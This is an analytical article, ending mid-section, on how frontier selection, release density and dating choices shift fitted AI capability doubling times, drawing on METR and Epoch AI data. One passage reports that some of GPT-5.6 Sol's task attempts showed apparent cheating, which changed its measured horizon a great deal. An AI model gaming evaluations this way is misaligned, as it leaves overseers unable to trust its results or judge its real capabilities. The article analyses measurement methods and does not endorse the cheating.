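# How release density and frontier selection affect fitted AI capability doubling times

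## How a doubling time is fitted, and the published estimates

An AI capability doubling time is how long it takes for a trend line, fitted to AI models' scores plotted by release date, to double. Researchers use it to describe how fast AI is progressing, and they extend the line to forecast what later models will be able to do. The best-known figures come from METR, a research non-profit, which puts the doubling time at more than six months for models released since 2019 but about three months for models released since 2024. Epoch AI, another research group, measures capability on a different scale and also finds a steeper trend since 2024.

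Before fitting such a line, an analyst must choose which models to include and what date to give each one. Frontier selection means fitting the line only to record-setting models, which scored higher than every earlier release when they came out, or only to models expected to be near the record. Release density is the number of models released, or entered in the data, per unit of time. The date is usually that of the model's public release, although its training ended earlier.

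### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's method starts by timing people on tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and had skilled professionals attempt most of them. The easiest take seconds, e.g. picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. One of the hardest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers estimated.

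Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the length of the task in human expert working time. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the model's record of successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. So h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

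With natural logarithms and β equal to 1, the odds of success are h divided by t. A model with a 60-minute horizon would then have odds of four to one (80%) on a 15-minute task and one to four (20%) on a four-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models reach 80% success is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1, so real curves are slightly flatter than in this example.

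Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a large family could dominate the fit. METR (2026) therefore weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI model takes to do them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes under the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

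Release dates play no part in estimating a model's horizon, as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A model's horizon would be the same if its developer had released it a year later, or if rivals had released fifty other models that month. The choice of models, their number and their release dates can therefore affect METR's doubling time only at the next step, when METR fits a line through the horizons.

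### From time horizons to a doubling time

That line is an ordinary least squares regression of log horizon on release date. On a base-2 logarithmic scale it has the form:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

Least squares fitting sets a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. One step up a log₂ scale is one doubling, so b is the number of doublings per day and the doubling time is 1/b days, or 0.693/b if the fit uses natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues define a model's release date as the day its developer first publicly announced it.

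Two models are enough to illustrate the conversion. Their horizons come from METR and their release dates from Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and has a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days later, on 24 November 2025, and has a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon grew 91-fold, which is about 6.51 doublings (log₂ 91). The slope is 6.51 / 986, or 0.0066 doublings per day, which gives a doubling time of 151 days.

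However, the result is sensitive to the choice of starting model. If the calculation starts instead from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.6 minutes, the doubling time falls to 116 days. The horizon had barely changed in the eight months between the two versions, and the later start excludes those months. A regression over many models depends less on any single one, though models at either end of the period still affect the slope most.

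Some large errors in the horizons hardly affect the slope. If every human time were too long by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, and the whole line would move up by one doubling without changing slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows or shrinks with task length matters more because it changes the slope. This could happen if METR's harder tasks had attracted stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

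The scale itself poses a related difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two count equally in the regression. They do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

### METR's estimates

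METR has published two main versions of its horizons. Time Horizon 1.0 uses the original 170 tasks and covers models up to November 2025. Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks but only 14 models, down from 33. All 14 date from 2023 or later, so METR filled in the earlier years with the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The last column of the table is an illustration calculated from the doubling times.

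| Source and version | Models released | Doubling time | Interval | Growth in horizon per year (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, current paper (2025) | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4 times |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.0 | 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6 times |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days | not given | 3.6 times |
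| METR, Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6 times |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9 times |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days | not given | 10 times |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17 times |

The intervals cover less uncertainty than a reader might assume. METR obtains them by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and refitting the line each time. It redraws task families, tasks and attempts, but keeps the list of models and their dates fixed. The intervals therefore show how much the estimate might vary with other tasks, but not with other models. The since-2023 interval under Time Horizon 1.1 ends at 161 days, where the long-run interval under Time Horizon 1.0 begins. This is weak evidence of a faster trend if the choice of models moved the estimate.

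Between the two versions, the since-2023 doubling time fell 21%, from 165 to 131 days, and METR described this as progress being 20% more rapid. But the growth rate, in doublings per day, is the inverse of the doubling time, so it rose 26% (165/131 ≈ 1.26). The two percentages differ more for larger changes. For example, halving the doubling time raises the growth rate by 100%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) compared rates when he put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, against 210 historically, and called progress around 50% faster.

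The January figures also predate METR's correction of 3 March 2026, which removed an unintended penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure. METR found that the change lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Lowering the recent horizons flattens the fitted line, so the January doubling times since 2023 and 2024 were probably a little too short. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the two-model doubling time above would lengthen from 151 to 159 days.

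The Time Horizon 1.1 series ends with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR added this model on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the suite had too few long tasks left. The same problem had already affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

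METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. Because the tasks have changed, a trend fitted to the new results is not a direct continuation of the estimates in the table. Newsroom America also gives the doubling time of METR's original plot as four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

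### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR relies on one suite of tasks, while Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each of around 200 models. The benchmarks vary in difficulty because any one of them can distinguish between models for only a short time, as weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI's statistical procedure estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve, as in METR's method, and depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

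The ECI has no outside unit. METR ties difficulty to minutes of human work, and minutes have a true zero, so a 60-minute horizon is twice a 30-minute one. On the ECI, only differences between scores have meaning. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 points from every model's score and every benchmark's difficulty, the predicted benchmark results and the 20-point gap would stay the same, but the ratio between the two models' scores would change from 1.15 to 1.67. Doubling therefore has no meaning on the ECI, and progress on the index can only be expressed in points per year.

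The two scales can still be compared by the relative change in their slopes. In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 (90% interval 6 to 11) and by about 15 points a year afterwards (13 to 18). Epoch AI identified April 2024 with a breakpoint test, which searches for when a trend changes slope. Before rounding, the later slope is 1.85 times the earlier one. As an illustration, the same relative increase in METR's growth rate would shorten a doubling time of 196 days to 106, close to the 109 days that METR found for models since 2024 under Time Horizon 1.0.

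The agreement is suggestive, but both organisations fit their trends to record-setting models, and estimates for a single year can differ widely. For 2024, ryan_greenblatt gave a doubling time of about 185 days, while Kwa and colleagues obtained 143 days from that year's models. In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, said that when she made her forecasts that January, it was ambiguous whether doubling had recently been faster than the long-run trend. The shorter recent figures could reflect faster progress or how analysts chose, counted and dated the models.

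## Choosing which models to count and how to date them

An analyst can fit the line to every model that has a score, to record-setting models only, or to the main releases of a few leading developers. Each option measures a different trend, so the doubling times can differ even if every score is correct.

A line fitted through every model shows how fast the average release is improving. It uses all the data, but the average depends on how many small, cheap models developers release. For example, Epoch AI lists five models released between 5 and 7 August 2025: GPT-5, its smaller versions GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Their ECI scores range from 139.6 to 150, a gap equal to about eight months of progress at the recent rate of about 15 points a year. If developers released many small models in the latest year, the end of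 the line would be lower even if the best models had improved as usual.

A line fitted to record-setting models shows how fast the best publicly available capability is rising, which is usually what forecasters and people assessing dangerous capabilities want to know. This choice also excludes small models automatically. But because models are selected by their scores, one with a lucky result is more likely to be included than an equally capable one with an unlucky result, and more releases mean more chances for luck.

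Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses "named releases", the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. A line fitted to these shows how fast the leading developers' flagship products are improving. The set includes flagships regardless of their scores. But developers choose model names partly for marketing, and limiting the set to three developers leaves out xAI's Grok 4, which held the record in METR's original data for 27 days in 2025.

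Epoch AI also converts the record-setting models into daily data in two ways. One assigns each day the best score available that day. The other interpolates between consecutive records, so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress just because it adds more points. Its broad conclusions are the same for the record-setting models, the named releases and both daily versions.

### How fragile a record can be

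In METR's original data, Grok 4 set a record of 109 minutes in July 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 passed it on 5 August with 114 minutes, and GPT-5 took the record two days later with 138. Claude Opus 4.1 beat Grok 4 by only five minutes, and its 95% interval runs from 56 to 215 minutes.

That interval overstates the uncertainty about the ranking, because all the models attempt the same tasks and an unusually hard set would lower all their horizons together. But a 5% lead is small compared with other sources of variation. When METR reran its original tasks on different evaluation software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Changes of that size could easily reverse the order of Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

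The order also depends on the scale. On the ECI, neither model set a record, because OpenAI's o3-pro had already scored higher than both in June.

Narrow records affect the fitted doubling time because each one adds a point to the regression. For example, a line through the five record-setting models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to GPT-5 in August gives a doubling time of about 160 days, using METR's original horizons and Epoch AI's dates. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.1 reduces it to 145 days, and leaving out Grok 4 as well reduces it to 135. These two models barely improved on the previous record and came out late in the period, so they flatten the line. The effect would be smaller over several years. Fitting the line to daily values of the record also reduces the effect, because Claude Opus 4.1 held the record for only two of the 164 days but supplies one of the five points in the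 regression.

For the newest models, whether a model sets a record can depend on the scoring rules. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that results are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models run out of tasks they can't do. The most extreme case so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts with apparent cheating as failures, but more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The lower figure is just short of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol would not set a record. The higher figure would set one, but it is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

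### Which models METR has measured

METR's data are already selected before anyone applies a filter, because METR chooses which models to test. For the first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) mostly used models that METR had already evaluated, because they could reuse the software that lets a model work on the tasks. They then added older models to extend the trend back to 2019.

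METR's current policy is to publish a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. But METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

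Leaving out a model that would have set a record can change the fitted trend, because the regression lacks that point and a later, weaker model may wrongly count as a record-setter. Some of these gaps are temporary. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added it eleven weeks later, on 3 February 2026. METR plots models by release date, so the delay doesn't move the point, but the latest part of the series may be incomplete at any given time.

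Resampling can't show what an untested model would have scored. Kwa and colleagues redrew their list of models at random in a separate check on their forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon, but this shows only how much the forecast depends on the models they had. They put little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 alone because it included only seven frontier models.

The selection became stricter with Time Horizon 1.1. METR says it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models because some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and some had been so far from the frontier that they were unlikely to change the trend. Seventeen of the original 33 models had set records, compared with 11 of the 14 in the new version.

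The new horizons, rather than the shorter list of models, seem to explain most of the fall in the doubling time for models since 2023, from 165 to 131 days. METR's comparison of the two versions gives both horizons for six models that set records under each: two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In an illustrative calculation using only these six models, a line through their original horizons gives a doubling time of 172 days, and a line through their new horizons gives 137. This 20% fall is almost the same as in METR's own figures. METR gives a similar explanation: the new tasks lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

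However, the same six models show how much a single narrow record can matter in a short series. Under Time Horizon 1.1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 barely beat the March version. Had it fallen short, it would have been excluded, and the doubling time would have been 151 days instead of 137. Excluding it lengthens the doubling time, unlike removing Claude Opus 4.1 in the earlier example, because the November version lowers the early end of the fitted line.

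### Does METR's selection produce the trend?

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay written when METR published Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in December 2025, argues that METR's choices partly build in the steady trend. It says that METR adds models to the plot only when it expects them to advance the frontier, and that developers are trying to improve at the kinds of task in METR's suite. It also says that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves even one more task will almost certainly continue the trend.

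The essay also points out that the estimates depend on few tasks. Most of the progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Descriptions of the possible tasks are public, and many of the tasks are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could train on similar problems and raise its model's horizon, perhaps without intending to.

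Two reanalyses weakened the argument about the logistic curve. A METR researcher replaced the curve with a deliberately crude alternative and still found exponential growth. Another reader estimated the horizons without assuming a curve and got wider intervals but a similar trend. The essay's author largely accepted that the choice of curve didn't matter.

The METR researcher offered a different explanation. The tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate, so equal gains in score correspond to equal numbers of doublings in time horizon. This supports part of the essay's case, because the exponential shape depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The essay's author could also reproduce the trend from each model's overall accuracy, without knowing which tasks it had solved. But the doubling time still depends on how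 fast scores rise. If they had risen half as fast, horizons would have taken about twice as long to double.

The claim about selection is only partly true of what METR did. In the original data, 16 of the 33 models did not set a record. METR's log of additions includes several models that were clearly behind the frontier, such as Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. The claim fits Time Horizon 1.1 better, since only three of its 14 models had not set a record. In either case, fitting the trend only to record-setting models would exclude the weaker ones, even if METR tested every model on the market.

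Selecting frontier models also can't create a lasting upward trend by itself. If models had stopped improving in 2023, testing only the most promising ones would have produced a few records by chance and then almost no more. But selecting this way can hide a recent stall. When progress stops, no new record appears, and the fitted line stays as steep as before until a later record falls well below it. A series that assigns the best available score to each day would start to flatten during the stall, so it is a useful check on the latest part of the trend.

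Targeted training is harder to rule out as an explanation. It would produce real improvement on METR's tasks, and no choice of models would remove it from the data. It would limit how far the doubling time applies to other kinds of work, but it would not mean that frontier selection produced the measured trend.

### Announcement, release or end of training

The date a model finishes training shows when its developer had the capability, while the public release date shows when everyone else could use it. Developers may announce a model before releasing it, and the model may change in between.

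METR defines a model's release date as the day of its first public announcement, but its data don't always follow that definition. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and METR's data use the April date. There is a reasonable case for this, because the model OpenAI showed in December, whose time horizon is unknown, appears to have been different from the one METR tested.

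Using the December date for o3 would also remove Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the record-setters, because it came out in February 2025 with a shorter horizon than o3. In the six-model illustration with the new horizons, moving o3 to 20 December and dropping Claude 3.7 Sonnet changes the doubling time only from 137 to 134 days. The change is small because o3 is not at either end of the series.

The early part of METR's trend has a different dating problem. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest substitutes they could get, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and gave them the originals' release dates. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data, lists these dates as 28 May 2020 and 15 March 2022. OpenAI advertises the substitutes as equivalent in performance. If they were in fact better, METR's early horizons are too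 long and its long-run trend is too flat. If both substitutes had twice the horizon of the originals, correcting this would shorten the long-run doubling time from 196 to about 186 days. The estimates for models since 2023 would not change, so the recent trend would differ slightly less from the long-run trend.

Other datasets also have dating quirks. Epoch AI dates the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April, and it dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, four days earlier than METR's data does. A difference of a few days hardly affects a fitted slope, but it could change which of two models counts as the record holder.

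### What a shrinking release lag would do

The release lag is the time between the end of a model's training and its public release. If every model had the same lag, replacing release dates with training dates would move the fitted line earlier without changing its slope. But if the lag has shrunk, release dates span a shorter period than training dates, which makes progress look faster than it was.

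Suppose that the lag falls steadily from 7 months to 2 over a 24-month span of releases. The first model finished training 7 months before the span began, and the last finished 2 months before it ended, so the training dates span 29 months. With a doubling time of 4.0 months by release date, the horizon doubles six times. Six doublings in 29 months gives a doubling time of 4.8 months by training date. The general formula for a steady change is:

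doubling time by training date = doubling time by release date × (1 + fall in lag / span of release dates)

The same fall in the lag matters more over a short span than a long one. For METR's models since 2023, whose releases span 986 days, correcting for a five-month fall would lengthen the doubling time from 131 to 151 days. For the full period since 2019, the doubling time would rise only from 196 to 208 days. A shrinking lag would therefore make the recent trend look faster relative to the long-run trend than it really was, and a growing lag would do the opposite.

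The starting figure in this example is realistic. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Evidence about recent models is much more limited. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release, and METR's evaluations normally take at least one to two weeks, so the lag was probably at least that long, and it could have been several months.

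The time between releases doesn't measure the lag between the end of training and release, because a developer can train several models at once and hold each of them back for months. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 four weeks apart in late 2025, but that doesn't show that lags have become shorter. The end of training has also become harder to define, as developers now do more reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. An analyst who counted from the end of initial training for GPT-4, but from the end of reinforcement learning for a newer model, would find a shorter lag even if nothing else had changed.

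Kwa and colleagues compared estimated training dates with release dates, one of several checks to which they say their results were "largely robust". They don't give a separate figure for this check, and they include models only up to early 2025.

The possible effect can be bounded even without better data, because a lag can't fall below zero. If the lag had fallen steadily from GPT-4's seven months to zero by the release of Claude Opus 4.5, METR's doubling time since 2023 would rise from 131 to about 159 days. If it had dropped to zero abruptly halfway through, the doubling time would be about 177 days, assuming evenly spaced releases. A steadily falling lag would have had to shrink by about 16 months, more than twice GPT-4's lag, to raise the doubling time to the long-run figure of 196 days.

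## How a rising number of releases changes the slope

Release density affects the slope of the fitted line only if the density changes during the period the line covers. If developers release eight models every half-year throughout that period instead of two, the best of each batch will probably score higher, but by about the same amount in every half-year, so the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same.

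More frequent releases could steepen the fitted line by giving developers more chances to set a record, replacing old records sooner, or adding more points to the later years of a regression. The illustrations below assume a true doubling time of 7 months, close to METR's first long-run estimate. They show how far each effect could move the fitted doubling time towards 4 months, close to METR's estimate for models since 2023.

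### More attempts at the record

Suppose that the horizons of models released in the same half-year vary around an average, and that they follow a normal distribution on a log₂ scale. The expected lead of the best of n models over the average is:

lead = s × E(n)

Here s is the spread (the standard deviation, in doublings) and E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. E(n) is 0.56 for two models, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight.

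METR's original data give a rough estimate of the spread. Five models in the data were released from June to August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, the five models' horizons range from 39 to 137 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. Including all ten models released since April lowers the standard deviation to 0.7.

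If the average horizon doubles every 7 months, it doubles 3.43 times in two years. If the number of releases per half-year rises from two to eight over that period, the best model's lead over the average grows by 0.9 × (1.42 − 0.56), or 0.77 doublings. The record therefore doubles 4.20 times in two years, a doubling time of 5.7 months. With a spread of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the doubling time would be 5.9 months.

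A doubling time of 4 months would require six doublings in two years. The extra releases would have to account for 2.57 of them, which requires a standard deviation of 3 doublings among models. A model one standard deviation above the average would then have eight times the average horizon. By comparison, the strongest of the five models from mid-2025 had only 3.5 times the horizon of the weakest.

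The effect also weakens as releases multiply. Going from two models to four raises E(n) by 0.47, and going from four to eight raises it by 0.39. The number of releases would have to grow faster and faster to keep steepening the line at the same rate. The calculation also overstates the effect by treating every release as an independent attempt at the record. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, for example, came out on the same day as GPT-5 and had little chance of beating it.

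If the models really differ in capability, this steeper line is correct. The best available model is better than it would have been with fewer releases, so the frontier has advanced faster even though the average release has not. But if the models' scores differ only because of measurement error, the apparent gain isn't real.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR ran five models on the same tasks with two sets of evaluation software. The differences between the two sets of results imply an error of roughly 0.3 doublings in each measurement. If that were the only source of spread, going from two releases to eight would shorten the doubling time only from 7 months to 6.5. If it is part of a total spread of 0.9, about a ninth of the 0.77 extra doublings comes from measurement error. The true share is probably higher, because rerunning the same tasks doesn't measure the error that arises when those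 tasks happen to suit a particular model.

The number of public releases can also understate how many model variants developers tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and found that a few developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best. In its simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected top score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. If developers test more variants each year before choosing one, record scores could rise faster even if the number of public releases stays constant.

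### Old records carried forward

A daily series that carries each record forward stays flat until the next one, while developers continue to make progress that the public can't yet see. The series lags behind that progress by the full time between records just before a new record, and by half that time on average. If the time between records shrinks, so does the lag, and the series rises more steeply than the true trend.

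Suppose the gap between records shrinks from 12 months to 2 over two years. The average delay, which is half the gap, falls from 6 months to 1, so the series covers 29 months of progress in 24 months. A true doubling time of 7 months then appears as 7 × 24/29, or 5.8 months. The arithmetic is the same as for a shrinking release lag.

A change in gaps of this size is realistic. In the table that Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-4's record on the ECI lasted 352 days, while the seven gaps between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 averaged 44 days. But even this change is far too small to shorten the fitted doubling time from 7 months to 4. For that, the average delay would have to fall by 18 months, so the gaps would have to start at more than three years.

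A regression on release-day points avoids the problem because each record enters once, on the day it was set, before it can become outdated. METR fits its doubling times this way, so outdated records can't explain its faster trend.

Epoch AI's interpolated daily series also avoids the problem. It connects each record to the next with a straight line, so if the records lie on one straight trend, the interpolated values do too, whether the gaps last a year or a week. Each month supplies the same number of points, however many models came out in it.

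A drawback of interpolation is that it assigns scores that no public model had reached. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini raised it to 136.6 twelve weeks later. Halfway between those dates, the interpolated score is 133.3, although the best public model still scored 130.0. Interpolation also does not correct for extra attempts at the record, because those attempts raise the records it interpolates between.

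Both effects could distort a daily series without interpolation. In the two illustrations combined, more attempts add 0.77 doublings and the shorter delay adds 0.71, which shortens the fitted doubling time from 7 months to 4.9.

### More points in the later years

Ordinary least squares gives every model the same weight, so if most of the models are recent, the recent period has more influence on a single line fitted to all the years. This affects the slope only if the trend bends, because when every point lies on one straight line, adding more points anywhere on that line leaves the slope unchanged.

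Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months for four years and then every 4 months for two years. A line fitted to one point per year gives a doubling time of 5.8 months. Adding a point every quarter in the last two years gives 5.7 months, and adding one every month gives 5.5. The effect is small because the early points are far from the middle of the period and so strongly influence the slope.

METR's results also suggest that the number of data points has little effect on the fitted doubling time. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's early estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was three to five months, and a later estimate with more models was about 3.5 months.

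### Progress between fixed dates

A simple way to remove the weighting is to compare the standing record on the same day each year, regardless of how many models came out. On 30 June 2023, the ECI record in Epoch AI's September 2026 table was GPT-4's 126.2. The gains and counts in the table below are illustrative calculations from the same data for the next three years. A release counts as close to the record if it beat the standing record or scored no more than 5 points below it.

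| Year to 30 June | Record at the end | Gain | All releases | Releases close to the record | New records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 | 58 | 8 | 4 |
| 2025 | 147.5 | 17.5 | 64 | 23 | 5 |
| 2026 | 162.5 | 15.0 | 68 | 26 | 8 |

The yearly gain more than quadrupled between the first year and the second, while the total number of releases rose by only 10%. The third year had more new records but a slightly smaller gain.

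The total number of releases doesn't reliably show how many were serious attempts at the record, because many entries from 2023 are small models that could never have set one. Releases close to the record almost tripled between the first two years. As a rough illustration, the extra attempts would add about 1.7 points on the ECI, or an eighth of the 13.7-point difference between the two yearly gains. This estimate multiplies the increase in E(n), from 1.42 for 8 models to 1.93 for 23, by the 3.4-point spread of the five models from mid-2025.

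The choice of date affects the yearly figures but not the overall pattern. The record stood at 126.2 at the end of 2023, 142.7 at the end of 2024 and 155.1 at the end of 2025, so it rose 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025. The 2024 gain is somewhat inflated because GPT-4's record was already nine months old when the year began. Much of the growth came in the second half of 2024, when o1-mini and the larger o1 raised the record by 12.7 points. Progress remained fast afterwards, at about 13 points a year from the end of 2024 to June 2026.

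Measurement error could explain some of the difference. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was at the bottom of that range, the first-year gain was 9.2 points instead of 3.8, still well below the later gains.

A more serious objection is that the comparison starts three months after GPT-4, which was a large step forward. GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, scores 118.6 in Epoch AI's December 2025 data. Starting from that score, the record rose by 11.4 points in the two years to June 2024 and by 32.5 in the next two. GPT-3.5's interval extends down to 104, but even from there the earlier gain would be about 26 points, still smaller than the later one.

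METR's original horizons give a less clear result. The record was 5.4 minutes in June 2023, 19 minutes a year later and 91 minutes in June 2025, so it doubled every 6.7 months in the first year and every 5.2 months in the second. Growth was faster still in the second half of 2025. But in the year to June 2023, GPT-4 had raised the record from GPT-3.5's 0.6 minutes to 5.4, a doubling time of 3.8 months. One exceptional model can therefore dominate a yearly comparison, and the apparent acceleration depends more on the starting date in METR's horizons than in the ECI.

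### What the number of records reveals

Epoch AI's September table lists 50 releases in 2023, 62 in 2024, 60 in 2025 and 58 by 13 August 2026. These included 1, 6, 7 and 4 new records, respectively, counting from GPT-4. The pace of releases in the table barely changed between 2024 and 2025 and rose sharply only in 2026. The table omits some models because the ECI requires scores on several benchmarks.

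The number of records expected by chance gives a baseline for these counts. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that if scores are random draws with no improvement over time, the nth entry has a 1 in n chance of setting a record, because each of the n entries is equally likely to be the best. This rule predicts about 1.5 records in Epoch AI's table from the start of 2024 to August 2026, but the table has 17.

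The same question arose over Olympic records, which fall more often than this rule predicts. Krug describes a model by Yang in which a growing population supplies more athletes for each Games. Yang estimated growth of about 8% between Games and concluded that this was too slow to explain how often records fell. Later researchers considered athletes who were themselves improving steadily. For one convenient distribution of scores, known as the Gumbel distribution, the chance that an entry sets a record then settles at:

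P = 1 − e^(−c/b)

Here c is the average improvement from one release to the next, and b measures how widely the scores vary. More frequent releases make c smaller, so each release is less likely to set a record. With a doubling time of 7 months and a spread of 0.9 doublings, going from 4 releases a year to 16 raises the expected number of records only from 1.8 to 2.3 a year. A large rise in records is therefore more likely to come from faster progress or less variation in scores than from extra releases alone.

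### Density in the debate over the faster trend

Few writers on the faster trend attribute it to denser data. Epoch AI comes closest, using an interpolated series to guard against the problem, but it found an acceleration with that series too. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* suggests the faster trend could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose. *How to game the METR plot* questions both the tasks and METR's choice of models, and Nguyen and Fithian question the scale.

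*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold for AI that automates AI research, based on whether a new model breaks the existing trend in AI progress. If analysts measured that trend with a series that carries old records forward, a change in release schedules could look like a change in the pace of progress.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* considers whether METR's methods produced the change, then looks for causes in how developers train models. It repeatedly removes a random 20% of the record-setting models and refits the trend. This tests whether a few models are responsible for the result, but it can't rule out an effect of rising release density, because it removes about the same proportion of models from the early and late years. A direct test would remove models only from the busier years until every year had the same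 number.

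## Testing whether the trend has accelerated

If progress became faster in 2024, the fitted trend should bend upwards that year. But part of a straight trend can also look steep by chance, so an analyst has to show that a bent line fits the data better than a straight one, and by more than its extra flexibility would explain.

### METR's early evidence

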